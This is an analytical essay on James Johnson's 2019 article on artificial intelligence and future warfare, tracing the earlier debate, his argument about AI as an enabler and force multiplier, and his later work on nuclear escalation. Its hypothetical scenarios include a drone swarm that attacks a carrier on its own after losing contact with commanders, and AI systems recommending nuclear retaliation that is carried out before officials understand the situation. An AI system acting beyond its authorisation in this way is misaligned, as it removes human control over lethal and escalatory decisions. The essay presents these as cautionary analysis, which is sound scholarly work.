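# James Johnson's 2019 article on artificial intelligence and future warfare

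## The debate over military AI before the article

In April 2019 James Johnson, a scholar of international security then at the University of Leicester, published a survey of the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in the journal *Defense & Security Analysis*. In *Artificial intelligence and future warfare*, Johnson (2019) argued that the technology's rapid spread, if left unchecked, could become a major source of instability and rivalry between great powers.

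Johnson presented the article as a remedy for a literature that had so far tended toward "broad speculation". How fair this criticism was depends on the earlier work, which relies on a few terms from computing and nuclear strategy.

### Terms

Most of these writers dealt with narrow AI, which engineers build or train for a limited set of tasks. The usual military example is Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video with software that can do little more than label objects in the footage. Its initial mission was to help locate Islamic State fighters.

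Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the single engagement, such as one fighter aircraft trying to outmanoeuvre another. The operational level is the campaign, which might involve weeks of coordinated air, sea and missile attacks to break through a coastline's defences. The strategic level covers a state's overall use of force and its deterrence of rivals, so it includes threats to the state's nuclear arsenal.

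Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains that in a stable crisis, two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to shoot first, and any war that starts is deliberate. For example, two nuclear powers whose warships collide in disputed waters can wait for an explanation if each is confident that its arsenal would survive an attack.

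That confidence comes from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines are the classic means, because an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagines shoals of small underwater robots that would detect tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field while waiting in the narrow passages submarines must travel through. Each robot is a tactical device, but a working shoal would weaken the guarantee of retaliation on which deterrence rests. Much of the early writing on military AI is about how tactical devices might have strategic effects like this one.

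### An enabler rather than a weapon

By 23 April 2018, Horowitz had published the best-known idea of this early period in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted the article's opening as *The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence* (2018). In it, he wrote that AI is, from a military point of view, an enabler like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. He gave the full argument the following month in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018).

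Horowitz begins by comparing AI to electricity. A missile or a railway does one job, but electricity is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy. It is also an enabler in the military sense, because it improves many weapons and functions without being a weapon itself. Horowitz puts AI in the same category because the same methods have very different uses. They can steer vehicles without supervision, including swarms of drones that coordinate with one another during a mission. They can sort information, and Project Maven's algorithm does much the same work as one that tags holiday photographs. They might also help commanders manage a battle. Horowitz credits the comparison with electricity to Andrew Ng of Stanford University, who had applied it to farming, manufacturing and health care.

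If AI is an enabler, having it does little by itself to decide who gains a military advantage. Horowitz's main historical case is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. Britain led the world in battleships, and its admirals saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for those ships. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz concludes from this and similar cases that the choices of governments and armed forces matter much more than the properties of the technology. He therefore disagrees with technological determinism, the view that technology shapes events more than political or organisational choices do. He adds that no armed force had yet used AI to make a military innovation, by which he means a significant change in how a force organises itself and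 fights.

Horowitz uses his own adoption capacity theory to assess who would gain from military AI. The theory holds that how fast an innovation spreads, and whom it favours, depends on how much money and organisational upheaval it requires. Project Maven, which uses software to analyse drone footage, requires little upheaval because it threatens nobody's career. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with large swarms of drones would cause more upheaval in an air force led by fighter pilots. Horowitz points to the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy declined to develop it into an armed aircraft and spent the money on a drone that refuels crewed jets.

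How long a leader's advantage lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology among states and other actors. Training an advanced AI algorithm takes a lot of expensive computing hardware, which favours rich actors, but the finished algorithm is software that needs far less hardware to run and is easier to copy. Horowitz therefore considers two cases.

In one scenario, commercial research drives progress, and military uses stay close to civilian ones. Companies in many countries have a profit motive to imitate each other, and armed forces can draw on what they produce, so first-mover advantages shrink. The competition resembles the late nineteenth-century contest over steel and chemicals more than the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes. With similar technology on all sides, the outcome depends on who has the better concept for using it. Horowitz cites the Battle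 of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had found a better way to combine them.

In the other case, the most valuable military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart. An algorithm that coordinates a battle at machine speed may be one example, and even ordinary image recognition must be hardened against an enemy who will try to fool it. Such systems are harder to copy, so early adopters keep their lead for longer and the competition narrows to powers such as the United States, China and Russia. A leading power that fails to adapt also has more to lose.

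Horowitz gives good reasons for both cases and does not say which will come true. His caution was reasonable in 2018, given that only half of the AI researchers in the surveys he cites expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. But because he leaves the question open, the comparison with electricity supports less of his argument than it first appears to. It draws attention to adoption but does not show how quickly a given military use will spread.

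Horowitz expected the major powers to face a security dilemma whether AI spread slowly or quickly. In a security dilemma, each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. Slow diffusion makes states fear that a rival will build a lead they cannot copy, and fast diffusion makes them race to keep up. Progress in AI is also much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so states will tend to assume the worst. Horowitz had thus already linked AI to great-power rivalry, and explained the link, before Johnson's article appeared.

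### Speed and judgement

Kareem Ayoub, an AI researcher at Oxford, and Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, had been bolder in a 2016 paper. They predicted that AI would very soon profoundly affect the conduct of strategy and would disrupt existing balances of power. Approaching strategy through psychology, they treated it as the work of human minds with their biases and asked what happens when machines take over part of that work. They focused on narrow AI in the near term and saw general AI as a more distant prospect.

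Payne discussed mission command in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), a blog post about the joint paper. Mission command is the British practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Satellite links had made it easier for senior officers to interfere. Payne expected autonomous weapons to push decisions back down to the battlefield, but to a machine. The machine's advantage is its speed, and consulting a superior slows it down and opens a communications link that an enemy can attack. A force that waits for human approval is likely to lose if the enemy's machines do not wait.

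Payne thought commanders could not write down their intentions completely in advance, because how hard to fight and how much to sacrifice often become clear only as events unfold. A machine could therefore follow its instructions and still do something nobody wanted. He nevertheless opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that adversaries were unlikely to cooperate and that the technology was changing too fast for agreed definitions.

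Missy Cummings doubted that machines were anywhere near ready for such decisions. Her analysis first came out in January 2017 and reappeared as the military chapter of a report from Chatham House, the London policy institute: Cummings, Roff and colleagues (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs*. She ranks tasks by the uncertainty they involve:

- Skills are at the bottom. Holding an aircraft steady is one, and feedback equations do it well if the sensors work.
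- Rules come next, like the procedure a pilot looks up when a fire light comes on.
- Knowledge-based reasoning starts where no procedure fits. Her example is the airline captain who lost both engines after leaving New York in 2009 and chose to land on the Hudson River.
- Expertise, at the top, is quick judgement under the greatest uncertainty, and the decision to release a weapon can require it.

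Computers of the time handled the lower two levels but struggled with the upper two. A drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, but it could not confirm from live video that it had found a particular person and that a strike would kill no bystanders. Cummings calls the algorithms brittle because nothing guaranteed that they would work on scenes even slightly different from those in their training data.

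Some of her evidence was already old when she used it. She quotes image-recognition accuracy of 15.8 per cent across some 22,000 categories of object and 60 to 70 per cent across 1,000, from papers published in 2012 and 2014. Her ranking of tasks by difficulty holds up better than these scores because it does not predict how long the harder tasks will stay hard.

Cummings also argued that aerospace and defence firms worldwide spent only about 15 per cent as much on research as the information and communication sector, and that the best engineers were following the larger budgets. She saw a risk that armed forces would field autonomous systems without the expertise to test them, whereas Horowitz expected the commercial lead to make the technology spread rapidly. These views are compatible, and together they are more worrying than either alone, because many states might acquire military AI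 quickly while few could check that it was safe.

Cummings's and Payne's arguments also fit together. If militaries can act faster by delegating decisions to machines before the machines can interpret ambiguous situations, commanders will face pressure to hand over the decisions that machines make worst.

### From the battlefield to deterrence

*Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019), published just before Johnson's article, was the most systematic attempt to trace these problems up to the nuclear level. Zachary Davis, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, drew on a September 2018 workshop and called the paper an initial survey. He divides the uses of AI in warfighting into those with mainly operational effects and those with mainly strategic effects. The operational uses are autonomous vehicles and swarms, simulations and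 wargames, and intelligence analysis. The strategic uses are surveillance that combines many streams of data, the targeting of important assets such as mobile missiles, missile defence, and cyber operations.

His central worry is the combined effect of several items on the strategic list. Better surveillance might let one state find and destroy most of a rival's nuclear forces, and better missile defence might stop the few missiles that survived. Even if the rival is unsure this would work, believing it possible is reason enough to hide and harden its forces, or to move towards launching on warning of an attack, which leaves far less room for error.

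Yet Davis does not predict that deterrence will fail. He thinks the basic calculation still holds, because even a first strike that destroyed all but a few of the enemy's weapons would risk catastrophe. He also lists stabilising effects, noting that better intelligence can lead to better decisions and that stronger conventional defences in Europe and Asia can discourage military adventures there.

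Davis worries more about speed. On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Ten days later, diplomacy had ended the crisis. Davis fears that AI-driven operations could take away that kind of time for diplomacy. The example makes the danger vivid, but it is only an analogy, since AI played no part in the crisis, and Davis had no modern case to offer alongside it.

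Davis's two categories were also hard to separate. He discussed Project Maven among the strategic uses in his March survey, but moved it to the tactical and operational ones in the later journal version of *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*. In both versions, he allows that tactical gains could add up to a strategic change.

### What was open in early 2019

"Broad speculation" only partly describes this literature, because specific uses of AI were easy to find in it. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) listed programs that learn to jam radio signals by playing against each other, and forged images that serve as decoys. It also described Project Voltron, a Pentagon effort to have autonomous systems find and repair security flaws across the US armed forces. Cummings had examined individual tasks.

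The field lacked evidence about AI's consequences. In September 2018 Payne called the strategic-studies literature on AI sparse, and Horowitz had noted the same shortage of systematic academic work a few months earlier. In 2026 Horowitz still found too little evidence to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically.

Several questions were therefore still open when Johnson's article came out. Nobody knew whether commercial or military research would produce the most important uses. No test had compared Payne's case for delegating to fast machines with Cummings's case against trusting them. Horowitz had limited himself to the balance of power and left particular uses to others, including autonomous weapons and the effect of AI in early warning and rapid targeting on crises between nuclear powers. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation had begun to address the nuclear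 questions in 2018, and Davis offered his own survey as an agenda that did not cover any one part in depth.

The existing debate left room for an article that followed particular uses of AI from the battlefield up to the strategic level, as Johnson's abstract promises, but less room for a new general framing. The idea of AI as an enabler, which Johnson also uses, had been in print for more than eleven months when his article appeared on 3 April 2019. The article came out within weeks of Davis's survey, so Johnson probably could not take account of it.

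## What the 2019 article argues

*Artificial intelligence and future warfare* is a 23-page peer-reviewed article (volume 35, issue 2, pages 147-169). Johnson, who also took his doctorate at Leicester, studied China before he turned to AI. According to his University of Aberdeen staff page, *Dr James Johnson*, he is fluent in Mandarin, and in 2018 he published a book on US-China military relations under President Obama. The article's keywords include "US-China relations", but in the abstract Johnson refers only to great powers and names none.

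The account that follows rests on the abstract and on later works that cite the article, chiefly Johnson's own. The argument has four steps:

1. AI improves weapons and military functions that already exist.
2. It spreads quickly.
3. Its spread creates uncertainties and vulnerabilities.
4. If nobody checks these, they could become a major source of instability and great-power rivalry.

The last three steps come from a single sentence of the abstract. The first is clearest in Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020), which sets out four themes about military AI and refers readers to the 2019 article for them. Johnson argues that AI is unlikely to change strategy by itself and will instead reinforce the effects of existing weapons, and that a state's beliefs about AI matter about as much as what AI can do. Johnson also argues that competition among several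 nuclear powers makes the technology more dangerous, and that the hope of an advantage may lead states to field unsafe systems too early. The 2020 wording may be sharper than the original, but these themes are the best guide to the reasoning behind the abstract.

### Enabler and force multiplier

Johnson states the first step of his argument most compactly in *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021), where he calls military AI a potential "enabler and force multiplier". He likens it to electricity, radios, radar and intelligence-gathering systems rather than to a weapon. He had already used "enabler" and "force multiplier" together in 2020.

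Calling AI an enabler, as Horowitz had done in 2018, means that it improves many weapons and functions, while calling it a force multiplier means that a force achieves more with it than its size would otherwise allow. A tanker aircraft is a force multiplier because it lets the same fighters stay in the air for longer, but it is hardly an enabler, since it only refuels. Conversely, software might be used in supply, maintenance and planning without multiplying force, because the staff spend as long checking its output as they once spent on the work.

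The two claims therefore need different evidence. A long list of uses is enough to show that AI is an enabler, but showing that it multiplies force requires comparing what a unit achieves with and without it. Little such evidence existed when Johnson wrote. Horowitz had judged in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the use of AI in warfare had not yet reached even the stage of the first tanks in the First World War.

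Johnson's 2021 book also mixes the two ideas when it compares AI to electricity and radar. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Radar has the much narrower job of detecting and tracking objects, and it is famous in military history as a force multiplier because in 1940 it let the Royal Air Force keep its fighters on the ground until German aircraft were on their way.

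The article's breadth is awkward because Johnson promises "specificity", and what is true of AI in general may not be true of a particular system. Johnson was right that the debate needed precision. Davis wrote that the national security community still had no common language for discussing AI, in a version of his survey published that October by NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

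The first step also assumes that improvements on the battlefield together have a strategic effect. Payne had given a reason to expect this in 2018, when he wrote that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would be usable in conflicts of every size and intensity. Johnson later became more cautious. In the 2019 abstract he expects several developments to have "genuine consequences" from the battlefield to the strategic level, but in the 2021 book he treats the tactical and operational effects as evident and the strategic effect as uncertain.

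### Project Maven as an example

Project Maven, the US programme that labels objects in drone footage, shows what a force multiplier does and what its limits are. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for the US Congress, noted that AI was already part of military operations in Iraq and Syria.

Labelling software saves time for the analysts who watch drone footage. It does not improve the drone's camera, range or missile accuracy. An analyst who can skip hours of empty road can cover more video in a shift, so the same number of people can watch a larger area. Analysts still have to decide what to look for, judge whether a labelled truck matters and notice when the software is wrong, and a commander then has to decide what to do about the truck.

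The same method has a strategic effect if a state uses it to find a rival's nuclear missiles. Many of these travel on trucks and survive by moving and hiding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that images of a region show 100,000 large vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. The software correctly flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It then flags about 47 launchers and 1,000 harmless trucks. The analysts have to check fewer than 1,050 vehicles instead of 100,000, so each of them can search roughly 95 times as much ground as before. But only about one flag in 22 is correct, and the software misses two or three launchers, each of which could destroy a city.

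The multiplier also applies to only one stage of the search, sorting the pictures. Faster sorting gains little if the pictures are scarce or out of date, and drones that circled freely over Iraq would not last long over Russia or China. The launchers may also drive away while analysts are still reviewing the flags.

The rival's planners cannot count on any of this because they cannot inspect the software. They do not know whether two or thirty of their launchers would survive an attack. Doubt alone may push a government into the precautions Davis had described, even before the software works. This fits Johnson's theme about perception, as does an incident he cites from 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone. He points to Chinese reports indicating that the motive was a perceived threat to China's nuclear-armed submarines.

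Johnson's argument emphasizes perception, so it is hard to refute by pointing to technical limits. For the same reason, it depends heavily on how governments behave when they are afraid. That is a question more about politics than about AI, and a single seized drone is weak evidence for answering it.

### From rapid spread to rivalry

The second step, that AI spreads quickly, was a reasonable guess for image recognition but a weaker one for software to manage battles. Horowitz had left open which kind of use would matter more, but Johnson writes of "rapid proliferation and diffusion" as if the question were settled.

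The step also assumes that having an algorithm is nearly the same as being able to fight with it. Horowitz quoted Cummings, who wrote that autonomous tanks, trucks and submarines were in development around the world, but that in almost all cases the agencies responsible were struggling to get them into operational use. Johnson conceded something similar in 2020, warning that his scenarios did not assume that armed forces could field such systems soon. The conclusion could still hold without this step, because Horowitz had shown that slow diffusion can frighten states too.

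Johnson's third step concerns "uncertainties and vulnerabilities". His 2020 article suggests what he meant. A state may be uncertain what a rival's system can do, or how its own will behave in situations its training data did not cover. The system may also be vulnerable to an enemy who tampers with the data it learns from or breaks into the network it runs on. Johnson's example is a persistent computer virus that infected American MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones in 2011. But people flew those drones by remote control, so the case shows a weakness of networked weapons in general, not the added danger of tampering with an AI system's training data.

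It is less clear that more uncertainty means less stability. In the example of the missile launchers, the defender has a reason to fire early because it does not know how many launchers would survive, but the attacker has a strong reason not to attack because it does not know whether it has found the last two or three. Johnson's argument holds only if the defender's fear outweighs the attacker's caution. That may often be true in a crisis, especially when one side has a small arsenal, but it does not follow from anything about AI.

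The fourth step in the argument moves from uncertainty to great-power rivalry, which can wear down the restraint that each side would prefer to keep. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate such decisions. If Chinese and Russian officials reason the same way, each country will hold back only as long as it trusts the others to do so.

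Work's remark raises a problem of cause and effect. In the 2019 abstract, the spread of AI is a source of rivalry, while in the 2020 themes, rivalry already exists and makes AI more dangerous. Both can be true, since rivals who adopt AI out of fear give each other new reasons for fear. The difference matters for policy because limits on AI could improve relations between the powers if AI is driving the rivalry, but might only make the contest safer, and would not end it, if the United States and China would compete anyway. Johnson's earlier work favours the view that they would. In an article on Chinese nuclear strategy, first published in 2018, he had already described an intense security dilemma between the two countries.

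Johnson also hedges his conclusion twice, writing that these uncertainties and vulnerabilities "could become a major potential source of instability". Almost no course of events would prove that wrong, so the claim is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

### Determinism and "left unchecked"

Johnson makes a much bolder claim at the start of the abstract, where he expects, based on recent developments, that AI's effect on armed forces, competition between states and world politics will be "deterministic and potentially transformative". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is an enabler, whose effect depends on who uses it and how. Even a weapon with a single purpose can have opposite effects in different circumstances. As Horowitz notes, the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but helped produce the stalemate of the First World War when both sides had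 it along with barbed wire.

Johnson's sentence closely resembles one of Horowitz's. In 2018, after citing Vladimir Putin, Elon Musk and others on the importance of AI, Horowitz wrote that such statements suggest "a large and potentially deterministic influence on global politics". He was describing a belief that he went on to dispute. Johnson presents the belief as a conclusion from recent developments, and in his sentence "potentially" qualifies "transformative", leaving "deterministic" unhedged.

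Johnson may have used "deterministic" loosely, as many people do, to mean only that AI's influence will be very large. If so, he does not contradict himself, but he still claims more than the first step supports, since a technology can improve many things without improving any of them very much.

If he meant the word strictly, the phrase "left unchecked" might save his argument. It implies that instability follows if nobody intervenes, so what governments do still matters. That fits the idea of an enabler but not strict determinism, because if technology settled the outcome, checking it would make no difference.

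Johnson's view is probably closest to a middle position, that governments could restrain their use of AI but competition makes it unlikely that they will. In 2020 he wrote that the advantages of AI could prove "irresistible" to nuclear-armed rivals. But on this view the pressure to use AI comes mainly from rivalry between states, a political cause that technological determinists play down.

Armed forces have sometimes held back from developing autonomous weapons. Johnson mentions Tacit Rainbow, a US Air Force missile that was partly a drone and was meant to attack radars. The programme ended in 1991, largely because of the risk that an autonomous weapon would make mistakes. The case shows that a military can restrain itself, but it is weak evidence about what the United States or China would do now, because the Cold War was ending and falling behind a rival carried less risk than usual.

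Johnson's warning about AI "left unchecked" makes most sense as a warning about how governments use it. If companies are spreading the technology as fast as the second step implies, governments have little chance of stopping the spread. They have more control over how their own forces use AI. For example, they can test a system before fielding it or keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. A warning about use is worth giving only if AI's influence is not deterministic.

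## How Johnson developed and revised the argument

By 2020 Johnson had narrowed his subject to the risk of nuclear war, above all between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, he concentrates on drone swarms and hypersonic weapons, which are missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. He asks how AI could make these weapons cause inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act by one side has an unintended effect on the other and makes the conflict more severe.

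In this narrower setting, the article's four themes (existing weapons, perception, rivalry and haste) form a chain that ends in the premature adoption of unreliable AI around nuclear weapons. Johnson calls this the most pressing risk.

The chain combines the danger of systems that work, such as a swarm that can find hidden missiles, with the danger of systems that fail, such as a warning system that raises false alarms. Careful testing would reduce the false alarms but make the swarm more frightening. Johnson ranks faulty systems as the more urgent problem, yet most of his scenarios involve systems that work as intended.

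### A symptom of faster warfare

Johnson's main revision in the 2020 article is to describe military AI as a "natural manifestation", rather than the origin, of a trend towards faster and more entangled warfare. Forces are entangled when nuclear and conventional weapons share equipment, such as a radar that warns of both kinds of attack or a missile that can carry either kind of warhead. A country might attack a shared radar only to protect its aircraft, but the attack would also blind the other side to a nuclear strike. Johnson traces the trend to better sensors, data processing and communications, and thinks it would probably have happened without AI, although AI multiplies its effects.

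In Johnson's hypersonic example, China's early-warning system detects a hypersonic weapon launched from the United States. Because the weapon can change course, Beijing does not know whether it is headed for China. Beijing also does not know what the weapon is meant to destroy or whether it carries a nuclear warhead. AI does not cause any of this uncertainty, but it might help to steer the weapon, which moves too fast for anyone to control by hand, and it might help China to detect the launch sooner. Johnson thinks earlier detection might make Beijing more confident that its forces would survive, or might only give Beijing longer to worry about a weapon it cannot identify.

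This position is more modest than the one in the 2019 abstract, where Johnson called AI's influence "deterministic" and described its spread as a potential source of instability in itself. It is also easier to defend. But if fast missiles and shared radars would create much of the danger even without AI, limits on AI would remove only part of it, and Johnson does not estimate how much. He also does not hold this position consistently. In the same article, he implies that AI adds some danger of its own by listing its "inherently destabilizing characteristics", including the speed it brings to warfare, the difficulty of explaining its outputs and its vulnerability to cyberattack.

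### The submarine example

Johnson's best test of the argument is the search for submarines that carry nuclear missiles. He begins with Sea Hunter, an uncrewed surface vessel that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed and the US Navy was testing for anti-submarine work. Some observers thought that many such vessels, working with underwater drones and sensors, could make submarines so easy to detect that they would no longer be the safest means of retaliation.

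Johnson reports serious technical objections to the idea of using drone swarms to find submarines. A drone's sensors probably could not reliably detect a submarine at great depth, and batteries limit the range of both the drones and their sensors. The ocean is so large that even a big swarm would have a negligible chance of finding a submarine on patrol. Drones also have trouble communicating with each other underwater.

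The problem is easier in narrow waters, where Payne had imagined his shoals of robots. In an invented example, a sensor that can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take at least 12,700 sensors, while watching a strait 100 kilometres wide would take ten. Johnson also quotes John Gower, a British rear admiral, who thought a fairly even spread of sensors might support a workable search in the open ocean too, since a searcher does not need to see all of it at once. A submarine must also be followed once it is found, and Johnson concedes that drones with enough range to do this were too slow. Some experts expected no reliable system for at least a decade, and others were more optimistic.

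Johnson answers the objections by arguing that belief in the threat may be enough to raise the risk of nuclear use. China has fewer missile submarines than the United States or Russia, so losing a few would matter more. The United States might send underwater drones to hunt only China's attack submarines, which do not carry nuclear weapons. But Chinese commanders could not inspect the drones' programming, and they might reasonably fear that drones able to find attack submarines could also find missile submarines. They would begin to doubt that their deterrent would survive, and in a crisis that doubt would put them under pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them, even though the United States never meant to threaten those weapons.

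Johnson adds that the less secure a state feels about its ability to retaliate, the more willing it may be to put autonomous systems into its own nuclear forces to protect them. Fear of the rival's drones would then lead to new risks of error in those forces.

As with the missile launchers, Johnson's reply about belief depends on how frightened governments behave. He acknowledges that testing the scenario would require a better understanding of how Chinese leaders think about their nuclear and conventional forces. A navy also knows a good deal about how hard its submarines are to find, so its government may not believe every claim about transparent oceans. Even a frightened government could respond without firing first, for example by keeping its submarines in defended waters near home or building more missiles on land. The reactions Johnson considers likely range from launching on warning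 and dropping a promise not to use nuclear weapons first to, in the extreme case, a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The example makes the milder reactions believable, and those are dangerous enough, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone would strike first.

### Washington's fears and the 2021 book

Governments ahead in the competition can misjudge a threat too. Johnson (2019) applied the point about perception to the United States in *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?*, an article published six months after the survey. He expected competition in AI and related technologies to narrow the US lead over China and, to a lesser extent, over smaller advanced powers. Many Americans already saw Chinese progress as a threat to that lead, so Washington would probably view even small Chinese advances in military terms and treat them as threats to national security.

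In the April abstract, Johnson warned about the rapid spread of AI in general, but in the October article he was most concerned with China catching up. The more specific claim makes the link to rivalry easier to follow, because a country can feel threatened by a shrinking lead long before it loses that lead.

In *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021), Johnson combined the two lines of work. The book has chapters on US-China crises, the hunt for nuclear weapons, swarms and hypersonic missiles, cyber operations, and delegating strategic decisions to machines. Johnson remained cautious about AI's strategic effect.

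Augusto Dall'Agnol, writing in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, praised the book's technical grounding for non-specialist readers. Mark Grzegorzewski, in *Intelligence and National Security*, thought its novelty lay in its treatment of intelligence. AI affects what information a state collects and how it analyses it, and so what the state perceives and does. The publisher chose these extracts to promote the book, so they don't show any doubts the reviewers had.

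Grzegorzewski's point also anticipated the direction of Johnson's later argument. In the submarine example, a rival misperceives AI. When AI analyses intelligence, it also affects how leaders perceive the rival.

### From force multiplier to strategic actor

Johnson took up this second problem in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article about command. It uses a model by the American military theorist John Boyd, who described decisions in combat as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Armed forces often treat the loop as a race, which favours machines. Johnson argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, the stage at which people make sense of what they observe by drawing on their culture, their experience and the situation as it unfolds. Johnson also argues that machines cannot do this reliably in war, where information is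 poor and the enemy reacts.

Johnson concludes that limiting AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its strategic effects. He expects the line to blur between prediction, which is supposed to be the machine's job, and judgement, which is supposed to be left to people. For example, a program that ranks targets for a ship's captain has made part of the decision before the captain sees the list. If the top target is a radar that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, a tactical recommendation has a strategic result. With this argument, Johnson explains more clearly than in the 2019 abstract how AI used on the battlefield could have strategic effects.

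Johnson next described AI as an actor. In *The AI Commander Problem*, Johnson (2023) examined the ethical and psychological dilemmas of people and machines working together in war. In a commentary summarising his thinking for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he writes that AI is "not only" a powerful force multiplier but potentially a strategic actor too. In his book *The AI Commander*, Johnson (2024) argues that AI cannot be merely a passive and neutral force multiplier of human cognition, and that it will probably become a strategic actor, by conscious choice or inadvertently.

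This departs from the earlier framing. Johnson was still comparing AI to electricity and radar in 2021, and neither of those becomes an actor. In 2020 he had also called it "axiomatic" for the time being that human decisions escalate a conflict, and had expected people to keep a good deal of control, especially over nuclear weapons. The book also describes AI as multiplying human thought, rather than the power of weapons and armed forces as in the earlier work. Unlike a tool that only strengthens a missile, one that helps someone think can change the decision to fire it.

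The "not only" in the commentary nevertheless means that Johnson was extending his old claim, not withdrawing it. In the European Leadership Network commentary, AI becomes a de facto strategic actor if people automate the cycle of military decisions. He calls such automation a bad idea and recommends limiting what AI systems may decide and having people approve their decisions. Paul Scharre of CNAS, in a comment printed with the book, likewise sums up its argument as saying that AI agents will become strategic actors but cannot replace human judgement in command. An actor in this sense is something whose outputs have strategic consequences, whether or not it has a strategy of its own.

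The commentary also contains Johnson's clearest statement on determinism. He calls the drive to combine AI with military capabilities "irreversible", but says its effects on people in war are not predetermined. This distinction could explain the word "deterministic" in the 2019 abstract, but he drew it four years later, so it cannot establish what he meant at the time.

### How much the machines decide

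In the same commentary, Johnson imagines a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 to show what an AI actor might do. A swarm of Chinese drones receives a warning about an approaching American aircraft carrier. The swarm's batteries are low and it cannot reach its commanders, so it orders an attack on its own, which cripples the carrier. The Pentagon then authorises a limited conventional strike on the naval base that houses China's missile submarines. Beijing believes the United States is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks American bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and, as a signal, detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

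In this story, machines make one strategically important decision, because nobody can communicate with them, and governments make the rest. The worst step results from the same misunderstanding as in the 2020 submarine example, in which a conventional attack is mistaken for an attack on the nuclear deterrent. The label "strategic actor" adds little to the explanation of that step.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Johnson (2025) adapts the story to give the machines a larger role. In this version, an American ship's AI system mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance mission for an attack and strikes first. China's AI systems recommend retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration, and the decision takes effect before the people in charge fully understand the situation. Johnson defends such fiction as a way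 to find paths to war that ordinary analysis might miss. That is a fair use of fiction, but his changes to the plot are not new evidence about machines.

The later version also depends on an unexplained step between an AI recommendation and a nuclear explosion. Either a government must have let a machine order the launch, or officers must have obeyed the machine in a hurry. Johnson wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that nuclear-armed powers agreed, at least for now, that the risk of an accidental exchange outweighed any benefit of automating a retaliatory launch. It is therefore more plausible that officers would obey the machine in a hurry, and Johnson's recent work centres on this possibility.

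Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, calls AI systems that advise commanders "active participants" in decisions rather than passive tools. He worries that people will trust these systems too much or treat them as if they were human, and he proposes training and a mandatory way to override them. Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, goes further and calls generative AI, which produces new text and images, a "synthetic cognitive and strategic actor". AI can play this role without commanding anything. It simulates what an adversary intends and how a crisis might unfold, and leaders may treat an unlikely path to nuclear war as a forecast. If one side then puts its forces on alert, the other may do the same, which seems to confirm the simulation.

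This is far from drones hunting submarines, but the danger still lies in what leaders believe. Johnson has also dropped the strongest word in the 2019 abstract. He writes in the 2026 article that these dynamics are not deterministic, and that AI could instead support restraint, given suitable institutions and design. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, another of his 2026 articles, argues that how a leader thinks matters as much as how the AI system works. Flexible leaders who think in probabilities and rigid ones who hold to a doctrine would differ in when they trust, question or override the same advice. If so, nobody can predict an AI adviser's effect on a crisis from the technology alone, which is close to what Horowitz said about armed forces in 2018.

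## What critics and later evidence show

### More of the same weapon

Johnson's claim that AI multiplies force leaves open what happens when both sides multiply theirs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, published eight months after Johnson's article, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why the two increases often do not cancel out.

They distinguish the arrival of a new kind of weapon from growth in the number of an existing kind. The first dreadnought battleship was a new kind of weapon, and Britain and Germany later raced to build more of them. The effects of greater numbers are more regular than those of a new weapon, which are hard to foresee because armed forces work out the tactics for it by trial and error.

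Suppose a ship carries 60 interceptors and each stops one drone. If 100 drones attack, 40 get through, and if 150 attack, 90 get through, so 50% more drones more than doubles the hits. If the ship also carries 50% more interceptors, 60 of the 150 drones still get through. A ship that can survive 50 hits would survive the original attack but not this one, even though both sides grew by the same proportion.

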